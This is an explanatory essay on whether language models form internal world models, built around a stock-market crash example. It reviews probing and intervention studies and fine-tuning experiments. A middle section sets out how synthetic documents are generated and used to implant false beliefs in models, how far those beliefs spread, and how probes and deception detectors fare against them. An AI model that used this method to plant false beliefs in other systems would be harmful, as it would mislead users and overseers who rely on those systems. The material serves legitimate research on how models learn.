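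Singh and colleagues automated the search by fitting a decision tree, a short series of yes-or-no questions about the board, to each neuron. The trees explained more than 70% of the variance for 913 of the 2,048 neurons in layer 5. In one experiment, the researchers switched off the neurons that responded to a pattern that makes a certain move legal. For squares outside the centre, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34.4% of cases, compared with 7.9% when a different pattern made the same move legal. The neurons therefore do much of what their trees describe, but the model must have other ways of predicting the move, because in most cases it still gave the move at least a tenth of its original probability.

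Some of these other mechanisms may not consist of local rules. In *Exploring how OthelloGPT computes its world model*, a bachelor's thesis project, Maar (2025) studied how the network computes its record of the board. Singh and colleagues credit Maar with finding circuits that carry changes of ownership from move to move across the whole board.

Readers of the heuristics report objected that local rules and a proper algorithm may be the same thing. An ordinary program for finding legal moves also runs through many local checks. If those checks all ran at once, as they do within a layer of a transformer, they could look like a mass of unrelated rules. One reader added that after a transformer computes the board for one move, it can't feed that board into its early layers to compute the next, which rules out the most obvious step-by-step method.

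The dispute is mainly about how the model computes the board. Lin and colleagues don't deny that probes can read the board from the activity or that changing it changes the predicted moves. The definition of a world model adopted at the start requires a simple way to read the state from the activity, but doesn't restrict how the network computes that state. A network that computes the board with a thousand rules can therefore meet the definition.

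The same applies to the market sentence. A model may well have separate rules for "bet on the fall", "sold just in time" and "moved everything into cash". If each rule directly changes the probabilities of particular verbs, the model has no representation of who gained. It has one if the rules all feed into a single record of whether the investor is better off, and the verbs depend on that record. The two kinds of network could behave identically on every test story, but only the second has a shared record, where a single change would affect all the verbs together.

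### Good predictions without a consistent state

Othello-GPT's internal board closely matches the real one, but other networks have learned to produce valid sequences without consistently tracking the underlying state. *Evaluating the World Model Implicit in a Generative Model* (Vafa et al., 2024) studied models trained on taxi routes through Manhattan. *Toward Consistent World Models with Multi-Token Prediction and Latent Semantic Enhancement* (Zhong, Liao et al., 2026) reports that these models predicted the next step almost perfectly but often failed to encode the street network as a whole. As a result, they produced invalid routes, and even small disturbances led to serious errors.

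The compression test from the taxi study checks whether the model treats different histories alike when they lead to the same state. For example, two taxis going to the same place have the same options once they reach the same corner, even if they took different routes there. Vafa and colleagues went on to study physical laws in 2025. In all these worlds, as in Othello, each move has only one possible result.

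*Do LLMs Understand Limit Order Book Dynamics?* (Chen and Glasserman, 2026) extended the test to a simulated market in which the next event is random. A limit order book lists the outstanding offers to buy and sell at each price. Traders add offers, cancel them or accept existing ones, and the rules determine which events are possible. For example, nobody can cancel an offer that isn't in the book. The main simulation had three prices and 756 possible states, and every valid event was equally likely. Each training sequence contained a starting state and a target state, followed by the events that led from one to the other.

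The researchers trained three transformers with about 86 million parameters. One learned from the shortest possible sequences, and the other two from random sequences with average lengths of about 20 and 50 events. They then compared the models with a table of how often each event had followed each state in the random sequences:

| | Generated sequences that were valid | States that passed the compression test |
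|---|---|---|
| Trained on shortest sequences | 99.4% | 61.1% |
| Trained on random sequences, average length 20 | 98.5% | 42.0% |
| Trained on random sequences, average length 50 | 95.5% | 48.0% |
| Table of frequencies | 0.7% | 99.9% |

The table rarely produced a valid sequence because it ignores the target. It passed the compression test because its predictions depend only on the current state. That makes it a useful check on the training data, which evidently contained enough examples of what follows each state. But the researchers gave the table the true state, while the transformers had the harder task of working it out from the events.

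The test is also strict. The researchers generated up to 30 continuations after one history, and the model passed only if it accepted all of them after the other history. Accepting a continuation meant giving each of its events a probability above 1%. If a model accepted each continuation independently with probability 97.5%, it would accept all 30 only 47% of the time (0.975³⁰). A score of 48% may therefore come from fairly rare errors.

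To measure the size of the errors, Chen and Glasserman used the total variation distance,

½ Σ |q(a) − p(a)|, summed over all events a,

where q is the model's probability and p the true one. It is 0 if the two always agree and 1 if they have no events in common. In one state with 20 equally likely events, the model gave five of them a combined probability of 91.4% instead of 25%, and the distance was 0.665. This was an extreme case. For the two models trained on random sequences, the average distance was 0.11 and 0.08 for the next event, and 0.28 and 0.21 for the next three events together.

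Some of these errors came from the history. In one example, two histories led to an identical book, but the model gave the same offer to buy a probability of 27.8% after one history and 0.2% after the other. More generally, the model trained on the shorter random sequences predicted too few purchases after a history with many of them. Its forecasts would show a pattern that didn't exist in the simulated market. With larger books of 8,281 and 41,553 states, the compression scores of the models trained on random sequences fell to between 23% and 34%.

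These same models did well when Chen and Glasserman probed their activity for the state of the book. So a network can encode the state accurately enough for a probe to find it and still make predictions that depend on irrelevant parts of the history. An intervention like the one on Othello-GPT would help show how much the predictions depend on the encoded state, but Chen and Glasserman don't report one. In the market example, a probe might correctly read that Ann is better off even though the model still gives "panicked" extra probability because "crash" occurred three times.

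### Inferring what kind of market it is

A second study of order books reaches a more favourable conclusion. Acero (2026), in *What Do Foundation Models for Market Microstructure Learn?*, trained transformers on simulated markets whose hidden settings varied, such as how often orders arrive or what share of traders follow recent price movements. The model saw only the orders. If h is the history so far and θ the hidden settings, the best possible prediction of the next token x is

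P(x|h) = ∫ P(x|h, θ) P(θ|h) dθ.

This is the sum over situations from the discussion of training, with an integral because the settings can vary continuously.

In the simplest simulation, Acero could compute the best possible prediction exactly. The transformer's average loss was 1.338, compared with 1.337 for the ideal predictor and 1.575 for a five-token model with backoff. After 512 orders, the difference between the transformer and the ideal predictor was too small to distinguish from zero. Next-token training thus led the network to make predictions that match a sum over hidden situations, a result the theory alone couldn't guarantee.

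Acero then looked for the settings inside the network. In a simulation with several types of trader, a linear probe explained 92% of the variance in the share of traders who follow price movements. A regression on 22 summary statistics of the same orders explained 52%, and a probe of an untrained network explained 42%. For the overall rate of orders in another simulation, the probe of the trained network explained 98%, the regression 97% and the probe of the untrained network 93%. The 98% is weaker evidence of learning than the 92%, because the untrained network gave almost the same result.

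Acero acknowledges that such probes don't show whether the model uses the settings, and leaves interventions to later work. The indirect argument is that the model couldn't predict so well without using the settings. This is convincing for the simplest simulation, though it doesn't show that the model uses the particular direction the probe found. The exact optimum was too hard to compute in the more complex simulations, so Acero compared the model with a predictor that is given the hidden state. Acero attributes the remaining difference to the unavoidable loss of accuracy from having to infer that state, but some of it could equally be the model's own error.

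The two studies are compatible because they test different things. The share of each type of trader stays the same throughout a simulation, so the model can estimate it from hundreds of orders, and mistakes about a few of them hardly matter. The exact contents of the book change with every event, and one mistake can make the next prediction wrong. When Acero let the model trained on several types of trader generate its own orders, small errors accumulated and the gap between buying and selling prices became unrealistic. The story of Ann and Ben is more like the book, because a single sentence determines who owns the shares and a later one can change it.

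The variety of the training data mattered more than its amount. Acero trained models on the same number of tokens drawn from different numbers of simulated markets. A model trained on one market had a loss of 3.57 on new markets, compared with 1.34 for a model trained on 256. If newspapers always describe a bet on a crash in the same few ways, more such articles may not lead a model to represent who gains.

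Zhong and colleagues consider another possible cause of inconsistent states, the training objective. Training a model to predict one token at a time does little to make it treat two histories alike if they only converge later. In small models trained on routes through random networks, the activity for two routes with the same destination and the same next position had an average similarity of only 0.29, where 1 means that the activity points in the same direction. The average rose to 0.44 when the models learned to predict four tokens ahead. But this training also encouraged impossible shortcuts, so Zhong and colleagues had to add terms to the loss to discourage them.

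### Which events a language model treats as plausible

Ordinary text has no fixed rules for which words can legally come next, but researchers can still ask whether a model distinguishes events that happen from events that don't. That is closer to the question of what people do after a crash.

Hu, Sosa and Ullman (2025), in *Shades of Zero*, wrote 70 phrases with four endings each. For example, baking a cake inside an oven is probable, inside an airfryer improbable, inside a freezer impossible, and inside a sigh inconceivable. People reliably sorted the phrases into these four groups. But when asked how likely the events were, they rated both the impossible and the inconceivable ones close to zero, with no measurable difference between the two.

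The probabilities from five language models, with between 124 million and 70 billion parameters, clearly separated all four groups of phrases, while those from a simpler, non-neural baseline did not. The frequency of whole phrases can't explain the result, because all four kinds are about equally rare in large collections of text. The models must have generalised from other text, though possibly through similarity of meaning. For example, "cake" is closer in meaning to "oven" than to "sigh", and a model could use that similarity without any information about heat.

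Lepori, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Is This Just Fantasy?*, looked for the same distinctions in the models' activity. For each pair of categories, they recorded the activity at the final full stop of two matching sentences, one from each category, and subtracted one recording from the other. Averaging over many such pairs gives a direction,

v = average of (r₊ − r₋),

where r₊ might be the activity after "Someone baked a cake inside an oven." and r₋ the activity after the version with a freezer. To classify a new pair of sentences, they computed r · v for each and took the one with the higher value as the more plausible. The result counts as evidence of a general distinction only if it holds for other sentences, so they tested the directions on three further collections.

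In models with at least 2 billion parameters, these directions classified the pairs at least as well as sentence probabilities did, and sometimes much better. This was also true of pairs in which word associations favour the wrong answer. For example, "The scientific research was funded by the microscope" makes no sense, while the same sentence ending in "traveler" describes a possible event. A model that only matched related words would choose "microscope", because it is closely related to research and "traveler" is unrelated. Smaller models gave less consistent results, and their sentence probabilities distinguished probable from inconceivable events better than the directions did.

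A sceptic could suggest that the direction only records how improbable the model rated the sentence. Lepori and colleagues compared the direction with the probability of the whole sentence, which also depends on words that have little to do with plausibility. A direction that only recorded the improbability of one crucial word, such as "beak" in the canary story, might separate the sentences better than that probability does, so the probability of the crucial word would be a harder baseline to beat.

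Lepori and colleagues also report preliminary evidence that changing the activity along these directions changes the text a model goes on to write, which suggests that the directions are not just by-products of the computation. But the directions concern the plausibility of events the model has already read about. In the market sentence, the model must predict the verb before it appears, and since an investor could easily do what either verb describes, the prediction depends on which verb suits this investor.

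### An intervention on who gains from the crash

Testing the crash case requires a direction in the model's internal activity that encodes who gains and doesn't depend on the words "crash" or "sold". In the four versions of the story, Ann either sells to Ben or buys from him, and the market then crashes or rises, so neither word alone determines who gains. The stories shouldn't describe anyone's feelings, and the researcher should record the activity where the next word is unlikely to describe a reaction, for example at the end of the sentence "It was a Tuesday."

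Let m be 1 for a crash and −1 for a rise, and r be 1 if Ann sold and −1 if she bought. As a simplification, suppose the activity is

x = B + mM + rR + mrG,

where B is the same in all four stories, M encodes the market's direction, R encodes Ann's role, and G encodes whether she is better off than if she hadn't traded. The product mr is 1 when she sold before a crash or bought before a rise. In these two stories, m and r both average 0, so the average activity is B + G. In the other two it is B − G. Subtracting the second from the first leaves 2G, and everything that depends only on the market or only on Ann's role cancels out. This is the method of Lepori and colleagues with a more careful choice of sentences.

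The direction should also label new stories with different wordings and names correctly, and more accurately than the same calculation does in a random network. It may work only for Ann, since a language model might have a separate direction for each person, as Othello-GPT does for each square.

For the intervention, take the story in which Ann buys the shares and the market crashes. The researcher adds 2G to the activity, which should change Ann from worse off to better off, and repeats this at the later layers. "Panicked" should then become less probable relative to "celebrated". But a direction that simply makes cheerful words more probable would have the same effect, so the researcher should also check other continuations:

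| Continuation | If the direction encodes Ann's position | If it only favours cheerful words |
|---|---|---|
| "When the news came, Ann" | "celebrated" gains on "panicked" | "celebrated" gains on "panicked" |
| "When the news came, Ben" | "celebrated" does not gain | "celebrated" gains on "panicked" |
| "Ann now had" | "more" gains on "less" | little change |
| "That day, share prices had" | "fallen" remains likely | "risen" may become more likely |

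Directions for emotions such as fear or joy could pass the first check even if the network never represented who had gained or lost money. For example, a network might compute fear directly from the word "crashed" and then predict "panicked" from fear. Reducing the fear would still make "panicked" less probable. An emotion direction shows only how the model gets from a feeling to a word. Testing the world-model explanation requires changing Ann's gain or loss and seeing whether the feeling changes as well.

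The size of the effect matters as much as its direction. In the invented figures for Ann and Ben, the gap between "panicked" and "celebrated" was 1.8 when Ann had bought the shares and 1.0 when she had sold them. If the intervention lowers the gap from 1.8 to 1.4, it reproduces

(1.8 − 1.4) ÷ (1.8 − 1.0) = 0.5,

or half of the difference that the real change of roles makes. The other half would have to come from something else, such as a rule that links "sold" directly to "celebrated". Adding a random direction of the same length shows how much of the change is due to mere disturbance. It would also be worth copying the activity from the story in which Ann sold into the one in which she bought, because activity from a real story is less likely to push the network into a state that never occurs in normal use.

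A failure would be harder to interpret. The researcher may have chosen the wrong layer or token, or the model may have recomputed Ann's position from the words of the story, which the intervention leaves unchanged. Li and colleagues had to change the activations in several layers of Othello-GPT for a similar reason.

The Othello-GPT work is closest to this experiment in method, but its network had only 25 million parameters and a vocabulary of 60 moves. Lepori and colleagues studied language models trained on ordinary text and included sentences with misleading cue words, but their directions represent how plausible an event is, not one person's position in it. The order-book studies used probes on a market but did not intervene.

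Errors are also harder to measure with investors than with Othello. Li and colleagues could count errors because the rules of the game determine exactly which moves are legal after a disc changes colour, but no rule determines how often someone who gains from a crash celebrates. The best available standard is how much the model's predictions change when the story itself says that Ann sold, and those predictions may themselves be wrong.

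## Changing the training text to see whether predictions follow

Besides writing test sentences, researchers can write new text, train a model on it, and see whether its predictions change to match. Training a finished model further, known as fine-tuning, costs far less than training one from scratch.

The main advantage over correlation is that an experimenter can change the cause directly, whereas Elazar and colleagues had to use a diagram of assumed causes to estimate the effect of changing a count. Suppose two copies of a model train on documents that differ only in what a crash does to people's debts. If their predictions differ by more than those of repeated training runs on the same documents, the difference in the documents must be the reason. The experimenter also knows every sentence in the new documents, so they can test the model with wordings that don't appear there.

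### Documents that assert a false fact

A false fact suits this purpose because the model is unlikely to have learned it already. Wang, Griffin and colleagues (2025), in *Modifying LLM Beliefs with Synthetic Document Finetuning*, describe a method developed mainly at the AI company Anthropic:

1. Write a detailed description of a world in which the false claim is true, and list the key facts.
2. Have a language model suggest types of document that might mention each fact, such as news articles or textbooks, and then specific documents of each type.
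3. Have it write the documents and revise them.
4. Fine-tune the model under study on about 40,000 of them, using next-token prediction.

The researchers then ask the model questions. They count it as believing a claim if it behaves consistently with that claim in a wide range of contexts. This definition concerns behaviour and doesn't specify what happens inside the network. In their hardest test, they give the model both the true and the false description and ask which is more likely.

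Wang and colleagues mainly used Claude 3.5 Haiku, one of Anthropic's smaller models. Its answers fitted most of the false claims, though less often in the hardest test, especially for implausible claims. After training on documents stating that gravity follows an inverse cube law (it follows an inverse square law), the model used the false law to solve a physics problem. When given both descriptions, it selected the true one. The training evidently added a rule that the model used in some contexts, without replacing what it had learned before.

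### How far the fact spreads

Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *Believe It or Not*, tested whether implanted facts affect answers to less direct questions. They implanted 24 false facts, one at a time, into Llama 3.3 70B, an openly available chat model. One was that bakers bake cakes at 450°F instead of 350°F. The tests included:

| Type of test | Example for the cake fact |
|---|---|
| Practical task | Write the code for a smart oven |
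| Direct consequence | Describe temperature safety rules in commercial bakeries |
| Rough estimate | Estimate a bakery's budget for maintaining equipment |

Estimating an oven's maintenance costs takes several steps, since hotter ovens may wear out sooner. Another language model judged whether each answer fitted the false fact or the true one better, and the researchers left out unclear answers. The fine-tuned models mostly followed the false facts, except those that contradicted basic knowledge. The false law of gravity even affected an estimate of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

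The variety of the documents mattered. Slocum and colleagues kept the number of documents at 40,000 and varied the number of different prompts used to generate them. Paraphrases of a single description worked about as well as varied documents for direct questions, but much worse for indirect ones. This could mean that varied text leads a model to connect the false fact with its other knowledge. But varied documents also contain more associations, and the descriptions used to generate them included possible implications of the false fact, so some documents may have stated a consequence that the tests treat as indirect. Ruling this out would require searching the documents for the subject of each test question and removing any that mention it.

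According to one of the 24 implanted facts, traders unconsciously place orders at prices related to the Fibonacci sequence, in which each number is the sum of the two before it. When asked to improve a trading program, the fine-tuned model suggested building this supposed habit into the program and cited the fictional researcher credited with discovering it. However, the request already mentioned that traders seemed to cluster their orders around "percentage-based retracement levels", which the implanted description also discusses. That phrase could have cued the answer, so the answer is weak evidence that the model had worked out how traders would behave.

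Most of the implanted facts also persisted when the researchers warned the model that it had just learned something false, and when another model argued against the facts in a debate. When the researchers put the false fact in the prompt instead of the training text, the model often abandoned it after the same challenges. This persistence doesn't favour either explanation, though, because a strong association between words may be just as hard to dislodge as a representation of the world.

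Ordinary truth probes, trained on unrelated statements, classified most implanted claims as true. For a stricter test, Slocum and colleagues implanted 20 false and 20 true facts into a smaller model and trained probes to tell true from false across many topics, including some where they had implanted nothing. When tested on a topic left out of its training, such a probe could still identify most of the implanted falsehoods. It missed all the false events dated after the model's original training data ended and three of the five dated shortly before. Even where it succeeded, it may have detected a difference in style, since the synthetic documents contained more words expressing surprise than ordinary web pages do.

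### Facts that did not take, and warnings that had no effect

The facts hardest to implant contradicted basic science, mathematics or history, such as the claim that 2 + 2 gives different results in different places. Slocum and colleagues could partly predict how well a fact would be implanted from the probability that the original model assigned to the false answer, which explained nearly 60% of the variance in most measures of success. For more plausible facts, 2,000 to 10,000 documents of about 500 tokens each were usually enough.

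Both explanations can account for this pattern. If the language model relies on word frequencies, a few thousand new documents can't outweigh all the earlier text about arithmetic. If it has a model of the world, a claim that conflicts with much of that world model should also be harder to add.

Slocum and colleagues found that putting a notice at the top of every document saying that its contents were false reduced belief only in the least plausible facts. *Negation Neglect* reports a similar result for a much larger model, Qwen3.5-397B-A17B. In one example, the documents described the singer Ed Sheeran winning the 100 metres at the 2024 Olympics, but repeatedly warned that the story was false. Across a set of such claims, training raised the average share of the model's answers that fitted the false story from 2.5% to 88.6%. Yet models recognised the claim as false when the same documents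 were in their prompt.

A reader who used these documents to update their picture of the world would conclude that Sheeran had not won. The fine-tuned model's behavior fit the frequency explanation better, since the documents repeatedly put his name together with the medal. But the result with the prompt shows that a model can take account of a warning while reading it. Completing the market sentence depends both on reading the situation and on what the model learned in training, so a model could represent the investor's position accurately and still rely on crude associations to predict the effect of a crash.

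### Learning "A is B" without "B is A"

An older result also suggests that models store facts in a form close to the text. In *The Reversal Curse*, Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) fine-tuned models on sentences about fictitious celebrities, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". Each celebrity's name came either always before the description or always after it. When the researchers gave a model the second half of such a sentence and asked for the first, it was no more likely to produce the right answer than a random one, as *Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) explains.

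This result is hard to explain with a simple version of the world-model explanation. If training had created a record that Barrington and the director are the same person, the model should be able to use it in either direction. A simple version of the frequency explanation also predicts that direction should not matter, because "Barrington" appears near "director" as often as the reverse. The result fits best with counts of ordered sequences, in which the film title comes after the name and training has not taught the model to predict the name from the title.

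Later work showed that the failure depends on the training method. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) reports that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, got about 80% right on one reversal task, while Llama, which predicts the next token, got 0%. A modified form of fine-tuning raised Llama's accuracy by about 70 percentage points. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues, in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024), also reduced the failure by training models on text in both directions while keeping names and other selected phrases intact. They note that the problem persists even with trillions of tokens of ordinary text. They attribute this to Zipf's law, under which a few things appear very often in text and most appear rarely, so a rare fact may appear in only one order.

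### Inferring a fact that no document states

Treutlein and colleagues (2024), in *Connecting the Dots*, found what looks like the opposite. They fine-tuned GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 on text that implied a fact without stating it. In one of their five tasks, the text gave only the distances between known cities and a city identified by a code. The model could then state that the city was Paris and use this to answer other questions, without first writing out its reasoning. GPT-4 did better than GPT-3.5, and fine-tuning sometimes worked even when putting the training examples in the prompt did not. *Out-of-Context Abduction* (2025) cites a later example of models that could describe the behaviour fine-tuning had taught them.

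Counts of word sequences in the new text can't explain the answer "Paris", because no document identifies the city. The model must have combined many distances with what it had already learned about geography. This fits the world-model explanation better, although a complex enough set of associations might produce the same answer.

The two results are compatible because only one of the connections lowers the loss. A network that treats the coded city as Paris can predict hundreds of different distances. With the celebrities, the name always comes first, so connecting the film title back to the name doesn't improve any prediction. Training thus seems to produce a general representation when the representation helps with many predictions in the text, but not simply because the fact would be useful to know.

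### A country where a crash cancels debt

The same approach could test the market sentence directly. Suppose a researcher invents a country, Velmora, where a law cancels all household debt if the stock market crashes. A family with a large mortgage and no shares would then gain from a crash. The training documents would include statutes, bank leaflets, court rulings and accounting guides, but none would describe how anyone feels about a crash or having a debt cancelled. The researcher would remove words for both fear and joy so that "crash" appears only with neutral words.

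Before and after training, the model has to complete a passage such as "Share prices in Velmora halved overnight. When the Morels thought of their mortgage, they". The score is the log-probability of "celebrated" minus that of "panicked". If the score rises for Velmora but not for Spain, the model has applied the law only where it holds.

A chain of associations could produce the same result, because the new documents connect "crash" with "debt cancelled" and earlier text connects "debt cancelled" with joy. Adding a second country helps to distinguish such a chain from a representation of who gains. In Velmora, a crash cancels household debt and a boom restores any debt cancelled earlier, while Ostrana has the opposite rule. The researcher can write the Velmoran documents and swap "crash" and "boom" to produce the Ostranan ones. Both sets then contain the same words equally often, and any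 favourable tone in the description of debt relief appears in both.

Three versions of the explanations predict different changes in the score:

| Test sentence | Only counts of "crash" with reactions | Chain through "debt cancelled" | Representation of who gains |
|---|---|---|---|
| Crash, borrower in Velmora | no change | rises | rises |
| Crash, borrower in Ostrana | no change | rises equally | does not rise |
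| Boom, borrower in Velmora | no change | rises | falls |
| Crash, lender in Velmora | no change | rises | does not rise |
| Crash, borrower in Spain | no change | may rise slightly | no change |

The lender is a useful test because cancelling a debt harms whoever is owed the money. With invented results for borrowers after a crash:

| Country | Score before | Score after | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
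| Velmora | −2.6 | −0.4 | 2.2 |
| Ostrana | −2.6 | −2.1 | 0.5 |
| Spain | −2.8 | −2.5 | 0.3 |

The difference between the two invented countries is 2.2 − 0.5 = 1.7, so the relative likelihood of "celebrated" has grown about 5.5 times as much for Velmora as for Ostrana. Training another copy of the model with the names swapped would show whether this difference arises simply because "Velmora" sounds more cheerful.

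Because of the reversal curse, the documents should mention the crash sometimes before the cancelled debt and sometimes after it. Models also tend to ignore warnings and denials, so a sentence saying that a crash does not cancel debt in Ostrana might teach the model the Velmoran law. The Ostranan documents should instead state what a crash does there.

### What could still go wrong

Comparing the countries prevents the earlier association between debt relief and joy from explaining the difference in predictions between them, but it does not remove the association. The researcher should not want to remove it entirely, because even a model that represents who gains needs to have learned that people like to be free of debt. It is still unclear whether the model applies two rules in sequence, "in Velmora a crash cancels debt" and "people celebrate cancelled debts", or works out who is better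 off. Predicting the lender's reaction correctly would be evidence that it works out who is better off, particularly in stories where the wording doesn't make it obvious who owes money to whom. The interventions described earlier could then test whether the prediction depends on a representation of who gains.

If the model still predicts panic, it may not have learned the law, so the researcher should ask it directly what happens to Velmoran mortgages after a crash. If it answers correctly, the next step is to state the law at the start of the test story. If "celebrated" then becomes more likely, the model can make the inference but didn't apply the law it learned in training, much as GPT-4 initially failed to apply the scoring rule of Quidditch.

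The model might also apply the law outside Velmora. Slocum and colleagues found that fine-tuned models sometimes brought up the implanted fact in answer to unrelated questions. Mixing in ordinary web pages reduced this, as did starting each synthetic document with a special tag. *What happens when you train models on false facts* reports that a model with 3 billion parameters changed related beliefs as expected, but also changed some that should have stayed the same. A model with 8 billion parameters preserved those more reliably, but its related beliefs didn't always change much. A small rise in the score for Spain may therefore be a side effect of the training, while a larger one would mean that the model had learned "a crash cancels debt" without limiting it to Velmora.

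Training a model on documents about an invented country may also weaken its ability to tell real things from invented ones. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, measured that ability by comparing the probabilities of "real" and "fictional" after a question about each thing. Models fine-tuned on a single false fact lost this ability. Such a model might treat Velmora as real, but it might also apply the new law to any unfamiliar country. Testing it on a third invented country that never appears in the training documents would show whether it does.

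Sutradhar and Roger also describe a method that could test many combinations of country, law and event without retraining the model for each one. They trained a single model on documents about thousands of false facts, with each document preceded by a tag containing its fact, and then put new facts in the tag. On simple questions, the share of answers that followed the new fact rose from 9% for the original model to 65% after training on 100 facts and 86% after 10,000. However, the law would then appear in the prompt, where its words can act as cues, so matched laws like those of Velmora and Ostrana would still be needed.

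*Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) warns that a model trained on synthetic documents may only be playing a role, or may hold to the implanted fact only in some contexts. This is a serious problem for researchers who want a model to be sincerely mistaken, but it matters less here, because even a model that treats Velmora as fiction has to predict what people there would do. The researcher should still run the test in several formats, such as a news report, a diary and a reply to a question, since the law may affect the prediction in some formats but not others.

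## Whose reaction the model predicts: author, character or assistant

A news report, a diary and a reply to a question can continue differently even if the model uses the same facts about crashes in all three. The word after "The market crashed and investors" can answer any of three questions:

- What would people do after a crash?
- What would the author of this text write about it?
- What would an AI assistant say about it, or which outcome does it favour?

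A base model's training loss depends only on how well it predicts what authors write. What people do after a crash matters because it influences that writing. The question of how an assistant would react arises when developers turn the base model into a chat model.

### One crash in four texts

Suppose a model has the same information about a crash in each of four texts, namely that most investors own shares, have lost money and are worried. These are invented probabilities for the next word:

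| Text | What the writer is doing | "panicked" | "celebrated" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Newspaper report | describing shareholders in general | 0.04 | 0.001 |
| Short seller's diary | describing friends who also bet on the fall | 0.01 | 0.05 |
| Anti-capitalist pamphlet | picking out the few who profited | 0.01 | 0.03 |
| Satirical column | saying the opposite of what happened | 0.02 | 0.10 |

"Celebrated" is the better prediction in the last three texts, for different reasons. In the diary, "investors" refers to different people. The pamphlet's author chooses which investors to mention, and the satirist doesn't expect anyone to believe the sentence. Predicting "celebrated" in the column doesn't mean that the model represents crashes as pleasing to shareholders. To check this, a researcher could continue each text with "By the evening, the average pension fund had". If the model uses the same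 information about the crash in each case, "lost" should remain more probable than "gained", at least in the three texts that are meant literally.

A text often doesn't reveal its genre at once, so a good predictor has to weigh several kinds of author, much as it weighs several situations. If a stands for a kind of author,

P(w|c) = Σ P(a|c) P(w|a, c), summed over all kinds of author a.

Suppose the market sentence comes from a newspaper with probability 0.90, a diary with 0.03, a pamphlet with 0.05 and a satirical column with 0.02. "Panicked" then has a probability of 0.037 and "celebrated" 0.006. Now suppose the text began with "The bank gave every ruined customer a commemorative pen", and that this sentence is 1,000 times as likely in satire as in each of the other three. The crash is the same, but the author is now probably a satirist, because the probability of satire has risen from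 0.02 to 0.95. This raises the probability of "celebrated" from 0.006 to 0.096 and lowers that of "panicked" from 0.037 to 0.021.

Word frequencies can explain this too, because the sentence about the pen may just be a cue for comic writing. Evidence that the model infers authors therefore has to meet the same standards as evidence that it represents situations.

### Inferring an author from a text

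Andreas (2022), in *Language Models as Agent Models*, describes writers as people with beliefs and desires, who form an intention to communicate something and then write it down. A language model is given only the text, but it can predict better if it infers the writer's beliefs, desires and intentions. For example, to continue "The best evidence that rutabagas are sentient is that", it has to predict what someone with this unusual belief would say next. Andreas claims that models sometimes infer partial representations of the beliefs, desires and intentions of a text's author and of the people in it, and that these representations then affect what the models predict.

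Andreas illustrates the claims with an imaginary encyclopedia. A third of its authors believe one set of statements, a third believe another set, and the rest believe both sets, including the contradictions. Andreas trained a small network on 10,000 articles of ten statements each, without author labels. A linear probe of the network's activity at the fifth token identified the kind of author with 98% accuracy. When Andreas started the network from its average activity for the first kind of author, it produced statements fitting that author 89% of the time. The network encoded the kind of author and used this information to generate text, although a world with three kinds of author is far simpler than the web.

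The evidence from larger models is less direct. Andreas cites a 2022 test with questions whose most common answer on the web is wrong. Models answered about 38% of them truthfully after a standard prompt. The figure rose to 58% when the prompt attributed the answers to a careful "Professor Smith", and fell below 20% when the prompt contained conspiracy theories. None of the prompts contained information about the questions, so the models must already have had some of the right answers available. But sober wording may simply make sober answers more likely, so the result doesn't show that the models represented a professor who wants to tell the truth.

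Andreas also cites experiments in which researchers edited a model's record of whether a beaker was full, and the model then wrote instructions that fit the edited record. Andreas treats this record as a belief of the simulated agent, but it could equally be a record of the situation, since the texts give no reason for the agent's belief to differ from the facts.

A character's beliefs can differ from the facts of the story. In one of Andreas's examples, a version of GPT-3 continued a story about Pat, who watches someone drop a bowling ball and a leaf in a vacuum. When Pat was a physicist, the model wrote that Pat expected them to fall at the same rate. When Pat had never seen the demonstration, it wrote that Pat expected the ball to land first, and added that this was incorrect. Similarly, an investor who bet on a market crash but is on a ship without news has made a profit she doesn't know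 about, so she has no reason to celebrate yet. *Language Models use Lookbacks to Track Beliefs* (2025) studies how models track such beliefs by intervening on their internal activity. In one test, the intervention should change the model's answer from "unknown" to the name of a drink.

### Recognising authors and imitating them

According to *Frontier models need only one text* (2026), current models can name the author of a text from that text alone, and do so more often when they rate the author's name as familiar. They can also imitate a user they recognise, at least well enough for another model to attribute the imitation to that user.

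*How Well Can Large Language Models Impersonate Individual Authors?* (2026) reports much weaker results for imitation. It measures the distance in style between an author's real reviews and the reviews a model generates in that author's name. The average distance is 0.197 between real reviews by the same author and 0.371 between those by different authors. An imitation counts as successful if its distance is below 0.265, and for several models only 0% to 3% of imitations were successful. The studies may disagree partly because this one uses a fixed measure of style, while the other looks at authors the models know and uses a model as the judge.

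The market sentence requires less than either test, because a model only needs to recognise that it is reading satire, which it can do without knowing who the author is or what they want. A stricter test would be to give the model the same letter about a crash twice, signed once by a fund manager who wants clients to stay invested and once by someone who sells insurance against crashes. If the model infers the author's aims, "panicked" should be more probable in the insurance seller's letter.

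Chat models can also write in an assigned role, or persona. *Disentangling Models from Personas in Heterogeneous LLM Simulations* (2026) analysed posts by several models in 43 personas. A classifier identified the persona from the text in 32.6% of cases, compared with about 2% by chance. But when the researchers averaged the vocabulary for each combination of model and persona, the closest match was the same model in a different persona 92% of the time. So a chat model asked to write a short seller's diary will change its words, but many of them will still reflect the model's own habits.

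### What training as an assistant changes

Assistant training goes beyond matching text frequencies by rewarding a model for answers that people or automatic checks rate highly. A continuation that is common in text can therefore become less probable if it makes a poor answer.

One common method also penalises the model for moving too far from its original probabilities. If p(y) is the original probability of an answer y, q(y) the new one, r(y) the reward and β the strength of the penalty, training tries to maximise

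Σ q(y) r(y) − β Σ q(y) log [q(y) ÷ p(y)], summed over all answers y.

The second sum is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which also appeared in the discussion of the training loss. The best q(y) is proportional to p(y) × exp(r(y) ÷ β). The difference between the log-probabilities of "panicked" and "celebrated" therefore becomes

new gap = old gap + [r("panicked") − r("celebrated")] ÷ β.

Suppose the old gap is 3.4, as before, and β is 0.1. If raters dislike alarming language and the reward for "panicked" is 0.2 lower than for "celebrated", the new gap is 3.4 − 0.2/0.1 = 1.4. "Panicked" falls from 30 times as probable as "celebrated" to four times, although the model has learned nothing new about crashes. Real training rewards whole answers and may not reach this optimum, but the example shows that a small preference among raters can substantially change a probability.

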